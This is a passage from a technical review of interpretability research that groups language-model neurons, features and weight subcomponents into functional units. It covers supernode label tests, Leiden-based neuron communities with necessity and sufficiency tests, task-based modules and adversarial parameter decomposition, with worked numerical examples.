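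The causal checks are more informative. For instance, Birardi and Paulo try to turn an answer about Indiana into one about Minnesota by suppressing Indiana's groups and amplifying Minnesota's, without freezing attention. They count the swap as a success if the model's continuation contains the first token of the new answer. They compare the groups with random sets with the same number of features in each layer, and with the graph's most influential features, chosen to match the groups' total influence.

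| Question about | Pairs | Groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author who created a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The groups clearly contain information about particular answers that random or merely influential features lack. But the success rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair and, if the default strength failed, searched for one that worked. Some combinations include features that directly promote the new answer. Amplifying those could produce "Saint Paul" even if the "Minnesota" group were wrong, so a successful swap doesn't prove that every group is labeled correctly.

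With Austin as the new answer and the other 49 states as starting points, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the human groups 38 times, a difference too small to favour either. People had annotated only the Dallas graph, so the human version still used automatic groups for the other state.

In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they didn't redirect the model to any particular alternative. A drop in the probability of the right answer is therefore weak evidence for a label, much weaker than a change to the specific answer that the label predicts.

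### Similar meaning, response and causal role

Patel and colleagues treat features as the same if they have similar meanings, as far as written descriptions capture them. Probe prompting treats features as the same if they respond similarly to a chosen set of prompts. ADAG groups neurons with similar causal roles, meaning that they depend on the same parts of the prompt and push the answer in the same direction. These criteria often give the same groups, but not always.

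For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one active feature responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This feature promotes another, which responds to any sum ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled a "6 + 9" feature from text examples, they mistook it for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of the numbers that followed in those texts. A different sum, such as 27 + 48, would distinguish the two, because the answer, 75, also ends in 5 but only the "sum ends in 5" feature should be active.

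One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas, but on this prompt it just helps represent the state. Another feature in the graph is active when "Austin" is the likely next word, but it makes the model less likely to output "Austin".

| Pair of features | Similar meaning? | Similar response to other prompts? | Similar causal role on this prompt? |
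|---|---|---|---|
| "6 + 9" and "sum ends in 5" | Seemingly, from text examples | No | Yes, both promote answers ending in 5 |
| Texan law and Texas in general | Partly | Only partly | Yes, both support "Texas" |
| Promoting and discouraging "Austin" | Both concern "Austin" | Yes | No, their effects are opposite |

ADAG would probably merge the two addition features even if its dataset included 27 + 48. It averages their similarity only over prompts on which both appear, so a prompt that activates just one of them doesn't lower their score. Probe prompting could separate them if one of its few test prompts happened to be a sum like 27 + 48. It would have more trouble separating the two "Austin" features, because its rules use only the features' activations, not their effects.

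The right kind of similarity depends on what the group is for. A researcher who wants to explain why the model gave one answer can reasonably merge features that have the same causal role on that prompt. Predicting what the model will do on other prompts also requires the merged features to respond similarly on those prompts.

### Why readable labels are not enough

Label scores measure whether a description helps someone recognise a group's members or predict when they are active. A group can score well even if the network doesn't use it as a unit. ADAG labelled every group, for example, but most groups had little effect on the answer when the researchers set them to zero. Some may matter only in combination with others, which readers can't tell from the labels. Birardi and Paulo cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that automatic interpretability scores can be similar for trained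 transformers and transformers with random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a high score alone isn't evidence of a learned mechanism.

Interventions provide better evidence, but researchers usually test a supernode by changing all its features together. Suppose only one of the ten features in a "Texas" group affects the answer. Suppressing the group would have the predicted effect, but so would suppressing any other group that contained that feature. The test supports the label without showing that the other nine features belong in the group.

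A stricter test is to change a supernode's members separately. For example, a researcher could strengthen one "Texas" feature and weaken another so that, according to the graph, their combined contribution to "say Austin" stays the same. If the features act as one unit, the answer should stay the same too. Ameisen and colleagues did not try to measure how coherent their supernodes were and left readers to judge whether the groupings were sensible.

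Even a group that passed this test might be valid only for the prompt that produced it. In a question about Texan courts, the legal side of the feature for Texan law could be what matters, as Lindsey and colleagues recognise for features of this kind. The feature might then belong in a different group.

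## Finding groups of neurons that recur across millions of prompts

To find functional units that a model uses on more than one prompt, researchers have to compare what happens inside it across many prompts. They can sort the prompts by behaviour and then look for the parts of the model involved in each one, or look directly for neurons that are repeatedly important together. Neither approach requires choosing the behaviours in advance.

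### Sorting behaviours before finding circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) began by sorting behaviours. From a large collection of text, they kept the places where Pythia-70M, a very small language model, gave the correct next token a probability above roughly 90% in some experiments and 74% in others. They dropped cases where the last token and the answer had appeared together earlier in the text, since the model can get these right by copying.

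They then described each remaining prediction by a list of numbers from inside the model and clustered the lists. For the numbers, they tried activations, the estimated effects of components, and gradients. The gradient shows how training on a prediction would change each weight, so two predictions with similar gradients probably rely on similar weights. With 100,000 predictions, the full gradients were too long to cluster, so they compressed each one to 30,000 numbers by random projection, then clustered the results with k-means.

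For each cluster, they estimated how much setting each autoencoder feature to zero would change the probability of the right token. The features with the largest estimated effects became the cluster's circuit. The process produced thousands of circuits.

Two of the published clusters each look like a single behaviour but involve several mechanisms, so a cluster of similar predictions does not necessarily correspond to one functional unit. In one cluster, the model continues a numbered sequence. Some features represent succession in general, while others detect a repeated pattern, such as "Chapter 3" followed by another "Chapter", and copy the 3. Together, these features lead the model to predict 4. In the other cluster, the model predicts "to". One feature promotes "to" directly after words such as "excited", and another promotes it after the object of a verb, as in "asked us to".

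Marks and colleagues checked their circuits for verb agreement by ablation, but they call how to evaluate the automatic clusters and circuits an open problem. They used features because about 100 of them accounted for as much of Pythia's verb agreement as about 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues have since eliminated that difference in number in a larger model, which makes searching for groups among the neurons themselves more attractive.

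### From ten million prompts to one graph

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that recur across millions of prompts. They call these groups communities, the usual term in network science for sets of nodes that are strongly connected to each other. The method finds the communities before anyone investigates what they do.

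The researchers ran the model on ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text. They added about half a million more from sources such as computer code, quizzes and other languages. For each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron at the last token:

a = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. If a neuron has an activation of 2, and log p rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, its score is 0.6. The score estimates how much log p would change if the neuron's activation were set to zero. The researchers kept the five neurons with the highest scores in each layer.

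Feucht and colleagues had linked 28 neurons in layer 18 to addition, which provides a way to check the scores. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores on sums included 17 of the 28. On questions about weekdays, the 40 highest-scoring neurons included 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had identified for that task. The score takes little compute, but it clearly misses some neurons.

The next step links neurons that often appear in the top five on the same prompts. Simply counting shared prompts would favour neurons that appear on a large share of prompts. If two neurons each appear on a million of the ten million prompts, they would appear together on about 100,000 by chance, so a count of 100,300 is close to what chance would produce. Two neurons that each appear on only 10,000 prompts would appear together about 10 times by chance, so a count of 60 is far more than expected.

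A z-score captures this difference by measuring how many standard deviations the observed count is from the expected one. It is about 1 for the first pair and 16 for the second. Shilov and colleagues drew an edge between two neurons if they appeared together at least five times with a z-score of at least 8, and weighted the edge by that z-score. They left out the last two layers, where the scores were spread over more neurons even on a single prompt.

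### Leiden clustering and its resolution

The graph doesn't determine how large a group should be. Shilov and colleagues divided it with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for the partition with the highest value of

H = Σ [e − γ × n(n − 1)/2]

The sum runs over all groups. For each group, e is the total weight of the edges inside it and n is its number of neurons, so n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. The resolution γ is subtracted once for every pair in the same group, whether or not an edge connects the pair. A group raises H only if the average weight per pair is greater than γ.

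In an example with four neurons, A, B, C and D, the edges A–B and C–D each have a weight of 300, and the other four edges each have a weight of 50. The table shows H for three ways of dividing the neurons.

| Resolution γ | One group of four | Two pairs | Four separate neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | **608** | 536 | 0 |
| 64 | 416 | **472** | 0 |
| 512 | −2,272 | −424 | **0** |

Each of the three answers is correct at its own resolution. *Community Detection in Signed Networks* notes that when every edge has a weight of 1, only values of the resolution parameter γ between 0 and 1 are useful, but that useful values can be higher in weighted networks. In the network Shilov and colleagues used, the weights are z-scores of 8 or more. They ran the algorithm with γ set to 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024, and pooled the results.

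Finding the best partition would take far too long, so the algorithm improves H in small steps. An older method, the Louvain algorithm, moves one node at a time to whichever group raises H most. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single node and starts again. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a flaw in Louvain. A node that connects two halves of a group may move elsewhere, leaving no link between them. If no remaining node can raise H by moving on its own, Louvain never separates the halves. In their experiments, up to 25% of Louvain's groups were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected.

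Before turning groups into single nodes, Leiden adds a step that breaks each group up and rebuilds it from well-connected pieces, which can then move separately. Traag and colleagues proved that every resulting group is connected. For neurons, this means that a chain of shared prompts links all the members of a group, but it doesn't show that they do anything together.

Shilov and colleagues discarded groups of more than 128 neurons. They also removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were in the top five of their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

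### Three tests for each group

The researchers tested the groups on about ten million new prompts. For a given group and set of layers, they set neurons to zero at the last token and measured the KL divergence between the normal prediction and the altered one. A group had to pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers:

- Necessity: zeroing the group's neurons must change the prediction, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
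- Sufficiency: zeroing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, must leave the prediction nearly the same, with a KL divergence of at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, must change the prediction, again by at least 0.7.

Without the third test, any group would count as sufficient in a layer that doesn't affect the model's output for the prompt. To interpret the thresholds, suppose the model is certain of the next token. With natural logarithms, a KL divergence of 0.7 then means that the token's probability falls to about 50%, and 0.2 means that it falls to about 82%.

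A group can pass using only some of its layers. The researchers list the group's layers in order and test every unbroken stretch of the list, so a group with neurons in six layers has 21 stretches to test on each prompt. They test a group only on prompts where at least one of its neurons is in the top five.

"Sufficient" here means sufficient while the attention heads, the MLP blocks of all other layers and everything at earlier tokens keep working normally, as it did for the 28 addition neurons.

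### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One group helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". The group therefore rarely does anything else that the tests can detect, but this percentage doesn't measure how often it is involved when the model reads "an". To measure that, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 other prompts ending in "an", without checking whether the group passed the tests on them. They focused on six of its neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

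| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in probability of the top token |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Zero all neurons except the four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Zero all neurons except the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers were enough to preserve most predictions. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential" with a probability of 75%, but without the group's six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial". Zeroing six random neurons instead had almost no effect. The group made little difference on a few prompts, for instance in set expressions such as "to give you an example", where the model can presumably predict the word from the phrase.

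Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers. This may be because many of the other neurons promote words that suit the meaning, such as "crucial", and the six are needed to suppress the words that don't start with a vowel.

This is much stronger evidence for a label than the supernode tests provided. The group is specific to "an", matters on most prompts that end in "an", and is nearly sufficient within its layers. Shilov and colleagues measured the other groups' behaviour less thoroughly, because most behaviours have less clear boundaries.

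#### Testing all 64 subsets

To find out how the six neurons work together, the researchers took 100 prompts on which the group passed. They kept all other neurons in the six layers at zero, except the always-on ones, and tested all 64 combinations of the six.

| Neurons kept (by layer) | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
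| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest by itself, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six matters. The backup heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit can lead to the same mistake.

Testing only for sufficiency could also mislead, by hiding the contribution of four of the six neurons. The neurons in layers 5 and 14 do almost as well as all six, but when those two are missing, the other four keep the divergence at 0.65 instead of 4.56. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

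Other groups are less redundant. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model predicts "Delta" with near certainty, but without these neurons it predicts "location". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 from this group raises the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The group might depend on attention heads that find the earlier name, but the researchers have not tested this.

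Two groups with very different structures can therefore pass the same tests. A group may consist of neurons that can nearly replace one another, one critical neuron with several supporting neurons, or neurons that carry out a sequence of steps. Someone who wants to edit or monitor the behaviour needs to know which structure the group has.

### How much the groups cover

At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3% of the new prompts when it had to account for only one layer's contribution. The share fell to 8.7% when a single group had to account for at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Much smaller groups, with no more than 16 neurons, still covered 6.7% of prompts for at least one layer and 2.5% for at least eight.

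The resolution made a large difference. The best single resolution, 256, covered 5.7% of prompts, while the six resolutions together covered 10.3%. Adding eight more raised this only to 10.4%. So no single resolution suits every group, but trying more of them would not help much.

With so many groups and sets of layers to try, some groups will pass by chance. In a smaller version of the experiment, based on one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. A shuffled group can probably pass if it contains one very influential neuron, like the one in layer 23. This baseline applies only to the one-layer criterion, so it doesn't show whether the 3.3% for twelve layers is better than chance.

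The researchers had GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, classify 5,281 groups found at a resolution of 256. For each group, they provided up to 100 prompts on which the group had passed, with the predictions before and after removing the group.

| Kind of behaviour | Share of groups | Share of prompts covered by these groups | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% | Promote "each" in "each other" |
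| Token suppression | 19.5% | 19.6% | Make "fraction" less likely |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% | Close a parenthesis |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% | Promote words about football |
| Sub-word completion | 8.0% | 6.0% | Finish a word split into tokens |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% | Multiply two numbers |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% | Choose a vowel after "an" |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% | – |

Grammar takes fewer groups than phrases do because each grammar group applies to many more sentences. Most of what the method finds is superficial. Retrieval and computation account for 2.9% of the prompts these groups cover, or less than 0.2% of all the new prompts.

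Some of the more interesting groups support arithmetic. An eight-neuron group in layers 18 and 19 helps with addition and related sums. After "43 active cases (40 at the border and", the model predicts "three", but without the group it predicts "four". A group of 42 neurons supports multiplication and division in several settings, from "2*8=" to converting kilometres into miles. The method found these groups in much the same way as it found those for common phrases, without being given a list of arithmetic problems organised by task.

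Shilov and colleagues treat the labels as illustrations that may be wrong or too broad. The tests support the weaker claim that a group is necessary and sufficient in some layers on particular prompts. GPT-5.6-terra then inferred the group's function from those same prompts. Except for the "an" group, the researchers did not systematically check whether a group is involved whenever its inferred function is needed.

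#### What the method leaves out

The method examines only the last token. When a model answers "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 when they first appear, and others may add them at the equals sign. The current version could find the second group but not its connection to the first. This is a serious limitation for studying any computation that takes several steps across a text.

A neuron may well take part in several mechanisms, but at each resolution Leiden puts it in only one group and leaves it out of the others. Pooling six resolutions allows some overlap, but only between groups found at different resolutions.

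The 90% of prompts without a passing group may still have small groups of important neurons. The data may include too few prompts of the right kind, the scores may miss the relevant neurons, or the clustering may split them up. Frequent behaviours are easier to find, which could partly explain why phrases and formatting dominate. Shilov and colleagues also suggest that training might concentrate frequent, precise operations in a few neurons because this protects them from interference, but they have not tested this.

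### Groups based on activity or on tasks

Other methods group components because they are active on the same texts or important for the same tasks.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided all the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into between 5 and 20 modules. Their method sorts the neurons and a set of sample texts at the same time, and pairs each set of neurons with one set of texts. It looks for the partition with the highest value of

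L = ξ × B

ξ is the average strength of activation over all matched pairs, meaning a neuron and a text in the same module. The researchers first rescale each neuron's activations so that naturally active neurons don't dominate. B rewards modules of similar size:

B = K / Σ 1/(|U||S|)

K is the number of modules, and |U| and |S| are the numbers of neurons and texts in each. If four neurons and four texts are split evenly between two modules, B = 2 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 4. If one module has three of each and the other has one of each, B falls to 2 / (1/9 + 1) = 1.8. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering, moves each neuron to the module where it raises L most, does the same for each text, and repeats until no neuron or text moves.

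Yu and colleagues then tested whether the modules carry information about what a text is for. They averaged the activations in each module and trained a simple classifier to predict the text's category from these averages. With 15 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.1% for modules found by k-means. They labelled the modules using a language model's summaries of the texts that strongly activated them. When they used 20 modules instead of 10, the "Algorithmic Programming" module split into more specialised ones, including one for analysing and debugging code.

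None of the main experiments changes a module and measures the effect on the output, so they show that the neurons in the programming module are unusually active on texts about programming, but not that the model needs them to write a program. The method also requires every neuron to belong to exactly one module and rewards equal module sizes, which imposes a structure that the model may not have. With ten modules, each contains a tenth of the network's neurons on average, while many of Shilov and colleagues' groups have fewer than ten neurons.

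When Shilov and colleagues chose the top five neurons by strength of activation alone, instead of activation times gradient, the resulting groups covered only 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups did. This shows that neurons that are strongly active together often aren't the ones that determine the next token, which is another reason for caution about grouping neurons by activity. It doesn't refute Yu and colleagues' result, because they were looking for much broader modules.

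#### Communities of weight matrices

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) uses much larger components. Each module is a whole weight matrix, such as one in a layer's attention or MLP block. The paper studies Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, a model derived from Llama.

They asked ChatGPT to list the skills needed for up to 100 questions from each of 174 datasets. Next, they pruned the model separately for each dataset, removing the weights that seemed least important for it, and recorded what share of each matrix survived. The link between skill i and matrix k is

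link(i, k) = Σ (questions in dataset j that need skill i) × (importance of matrix k for dataset j)

where the sum runs over the datasets. The importance is the surviving share of the matrix, reduced if pruning changed the model's accuracy on that dataset. Two matrices are strongly connected if they have strong links to the same skills, and the Louvain algorithm divides them into communities. By this formula, two skills that ChatGPT assigns to the same questions will have identical links, even if the model handles them quite differently.

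The communities of matrices had distinct mixtures of skills. But when Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills by the matrices they shared, the groups matched standard categories, such as memory and social cognition, only about as well as expected by chance.

They fine-tuned only the community associated with a set of skills. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning a random set of matrices of the same size, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Fine-tuning all the matrices worked best. The experiment tests where new training is most useful, which is not quite the same as where the model already performs a skill. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that each community is specialised for its associated skills.

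#### Neurons shared by related tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) also started from tasks but worked with single neurons and ablated them. The researchers chose 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, four areas that rely on different networks in the human brain. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of neurons most important for each task in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

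Two tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different areas. When the researchers clustered the tasks by shared neurons alone, the clusters roughly matched the four areas, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Bhandari and colleagues' score on the same kind of scale stayed near 0. Whole matrices may be too coarse to show a division that exists among neurons, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

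Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of the neurons important for one task with those from the altered prompts, and measured accuracy on every other task.

| Area of the neurons' task | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the area | Fall in accuracy in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
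| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The averages were 25.9% within an area and 2.5% across areas. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average value gave similar results. Similar vocabulary within an area could explain some of the pattern. But GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else, even though it can represent words about objects and people.

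These interventions support the four broad labels far better than a module's activity or fine-tuning results could, but they don't establish four compact functional units. Tasks in the same area still depend mostly on different neurons, and some of those tasks are close variants, such as arithmetic in different formats. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where removing the neurons for one task usually has little effect on the others.

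## Grouping pieces of the weights into mechanisms

Neurons, attention heads and features describe what happens while a network runs. Parameter decomposition looks for functional units in the weights, which are the same for every input. It splits the weight matrices into many simple pieces, learns which pieces the network needs on each input, and can then group pieces the network tends to need on the same inputs.

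Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They argue that although a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, a single direction in the space of all the network's weights would still hold this fact. Changing the weights along that direction would change the output on inputs that use the fact, but removing that part of the weights should make no difference on any other input.

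### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. The simplest kind of matrix has rank one, which means that it is the product of a column vector U and a row vector Vᵀ. It computes

UVᵀx = U(V·x)

V determines what the piece reads from the input, and U determines what it writes to the output. Suppose V is (1, 1) and U is (2, 0). For the input (3, 1), V·x is 4, so the piece writes (8, 0). For the input (1, −1), V·x is 0 and the piece writes nothing, so removing it would not change the network's output on that input.

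Parameter decomposition writes each matrix as a sum of such pieces, called parameter subcomponents:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ + Δ

Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. The number of subcomponents, C, can be larger than the number of rows or columns in the matrix. This allows for superposition, in which a layer carries out more operations than it has neurons.

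A matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and most of them reveal nothing about how the network works. The current version of the method, from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore makes four demands:

- The subcomponents, together with Δ, add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few subcomponents as possible on any one input.
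- Removing the subcomponents that an input doesn't need, in any combination and to any degree, leaves the output nearly the same.
- Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

To apply the second and third demands, the researchers train another network alongside the subcomponents. At every token position, it gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which predicts how far the subcomponent can be scaled down there without affecting the output. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

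m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.4, it can take any value from 0.4 to 1. The training loss penalises high values of g, and it also penalises any difference between the masked network's predictions and the original ones, measured by KL divergence.

The words "in any combination" make the third demand much stricter than the usual test of sufficiency, which removes everything outside a circuit at once. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of an answer by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both count as unnecessary under the usual test. But removing only one changes the score by 5, so both count as necessary under the third demand.

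### Three versions of the method

In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, each component was a complete set of weights for the whole network rather than a rank-one piece. For each input, Braun and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much every component contributed to the output. They kept the k components with the highest estimates and trained these to reproduce the output by themselves. A further penalty favoured low-rank components. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, including one that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons.

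The method had three faults that made it impractical for larger networks. Storing so many full-sized components takes a lot of memory, in the worst case growing with the square of the number of weights. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many components, k, would be active at once, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a real network uses at once. Finally, the method relied on gradients, which give only a rough estimate of what would happen if a component were missing.

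*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) fixed all three problems. It used rank-one subcomponents, which are far smaller. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns contains about 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-one piece of it needs only 3,840. The learned causal importances replaced both k and the gradient estimates. To check that unneeded subcomponents could be removed, the method drew r at random at each training step.

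In the toy model with 100 functions, the first method split the MLP's output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function. The new method found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, which suggests that the matrix works as a single block. The researchers think the first method's answer was wrong because k was poorly chosen.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted this version to transformers. The network that predicted causal importance had processed each token separately, so it might have had to treat both occurrences of "bank" alike in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", though the second matters more for what follows. Christensen and Smith gave the network an attention mechanism so it could take other tokens into account. They then decomposed a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier marker and copy the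 token after it. The method recovered the expected two steps. Five of the six matrices they analysed needed one subcomponent each, and the other needed 11, probably because it has to convey which of 128 possible tokens to copy.

Random masks were too weak a test for language models, because a decomposition could do well on nearly all random combinations and still fail badly on a few. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, without further training, they could choose masks for the supposedly unneeded subcomponents that made the predictions worse than random ones. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also searches for harmful masks during training. It adjusts the values of r step by step to make the output as wrong as possible, while training the subcomponents to withstand these changes.

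The 2026 version also corrects a fault in how the method measured simplicity. A rank-one piece can still do two unrelated jobs, for example one when V·x is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. The earlier penalty gave no reason to separate them. One subcomponent that the network needs at eight positions costs as much as two that it needs at four positions each. The new penalty for a subcomponent that the network needs at s positions is proportional to

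s × log₂(1 + s)

This comes to 25.4 for the single subcomponent and 18.6 for the pair, so splitting is now cheaper.

### Merging subcomponents by description length

A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, but a mechanism may need several of these pieces, sometimes from different matrices. The 2025 toy models were simple enough for the researchers to recognise the groups by eye. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a clustering method based on minimum description length, under which the best grouping is the one that gives the shortest description of the data.

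Suppose the subcomponents are divided into k groups. A group counts as active at a token position if at least one of its members has a causal importance above 0.01 there. Let s be the number of positions where the group is active and r the number of subcomponents in it. The total cost is

L = Σ s(log₂ k + αr)

where the sum runs over all groups. The two parts correspond to two readers. One already has the full list of groups and only has to be told which ones are active, which takes log₂ k bits for each (10 bits if there are 1,024 groups). The other wants to understand a single input without the list, and so has to be given the weights of every active group. The length of that description is proportional to r. The researcher chooses α, which sets how much the second reader's needs count.

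The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in a group of its own and repeatedly merges two groups. If S is the sum of s over all groups, and m is the number of positions where at least one of groups i and j is active, merging them changes the cost by

ΔL = (S − sᵢ − sⱼ) × log₂((k − 1)/k)
+ m log₂(k − 1) − (sᵢ + sⱼ) log₂ k
+ α[m(rᵢ + rⱼ) − sᵢrᵢ − sⱼrⱼ]

The first line is a small saving on all the other groups, because names can be slightly shorter when the list has one fewer entry. The second line is the saving on the two merged groups, because one name replaces two wherever both are active. The third line is the length that merging adds, because the description must now include the subcomponents of both groups even where only one was active.

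(The paper writes m with a symbol that it also uses for the number of positions where both groups are active. Only the count used here leads to the paper's own condition for merging.)

For example, take two single subcomponents among 1,024 groups, each active at 100 positions.

| | Active together at 90 positions | Active together at 50 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Positions where the merged group is active | 110 | 150 |
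| Bits saved on names | 900 | 500 |
| Extra subcomponents to describe | 20 | 100 |
| Merging lowers the cost if α is below | 45 | 5 |

In the first column, the two subcomponents need 200 names before the merger and 110 after it, at 10 bits each. The description contains 200 subcomponents before and 220 after. Merging therefore pays if 20α is less than 900. For two equally frequent subcomponents, with c as the share of one's active positions where the other is active too, the general condition is

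α < c/(1 − c) × (log₂ k)/2

This ignores the small saving on the other groups. If all 1,024 groups were active equally often, that saving would be about 144 bits and would raise the two limits to roughly 52 and 6.

Always choosing the merger with the lowest ΔL could lead to a poor result, because an early choice may rule out better groupings later. The algorithm therefore ranks all possible mergers from lowest ΔL to highest and picks one at random, with a probability proportional to e^(−0.2J) for the merger in position J, counting from zero. It picks the top-ranked merger about 18% of the time and one of the top five about 63% of the time. It keeps merging until everything is in one group. Bushnaq and colleagues then use the groups from the point where ΔL crossed zero, after which further merging made the description longer.

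The researchers rarely used these groups and did not tune α carefully, because most single subcomponents already made sense without clustering. The method compares subcomponents only at the same token position. In a mechanism that copies earlier text, one part may act at the earlier token and another at the current one, so the method may fail to group them. Like the neuron communities found across millions of prompts, the groups are based on co-occurrence, so each group's function still needs to be tested.

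### Joining explanations of single inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues have another reason for requiring that unneeded subcomponents be removable in any combination. They want to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of many, which would matter most for models too large to explain all at once.

They illustrate the problem with a decomposition that satisfies a weaker demand but explains nothing. It has one component for each input in the training data, which produces the network's output on that input. That component has a causal importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on every other. A final component, which is never active, makes the components sum to the original weights. On each training input, the one active component gives exactly the right output when all the others are absent. But this is only a lookup table. Someone could build everything except the final component without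 examining the network's weights, and the table would give no information about new inputs.

The stricter demand rules this out. It requires that a component invented for one input can be left on for another input that doesn't need it. Leaving it on would normally spoil the output, because nothing makes it compatible with the component invented for the second input.

Suppose that in a genuine decomposition, the network needs only subcomponents A and B for one input, and only B and C for another. Leaving C on for the first input should do no harm, and neither should leaving A on for the second. A network that contains only A, B and C should therefore handle both inputs. In principle, a researcher could keep adding inputs until the explanation covered a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets, and then broader ones.

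The argument is sound if the third demand is met, but the published decomposition meets it only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by searching progressively harder for harmful masks.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Even 0.83 is a substantial change, since Shilov and colleagues treated a divergence of 0.7 as enough to show that a group of neurons was necessary for a prediction. After 320 steps, the predictions are unrelated to the original ones, although the search could alter only what the decomposition had labelled as unneeded.

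However, even a correct decomposition can't be expected to be completely robust. In a network with superposition, each inactive mechanism adds a little noise, and these contributions mostly cancel out. An unrestricted search could remove all the negative contributions and keep the positive ones, which would change the output. To make this harder, the researchers use the same masks for every text in a test batch, so the search has to find faults that affect many inputs.

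Ordinary combinations do much less damage. With random masks, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84. Someone who joins explanations will also choose subcomponents for their relevance, not to cause the most damage. The researchers are unsure how much robustness joining requires or whether this decomposition has enough. The property is a goal of the training, but it won't be established for the model until someone joins many explanations and checks the result on each input.

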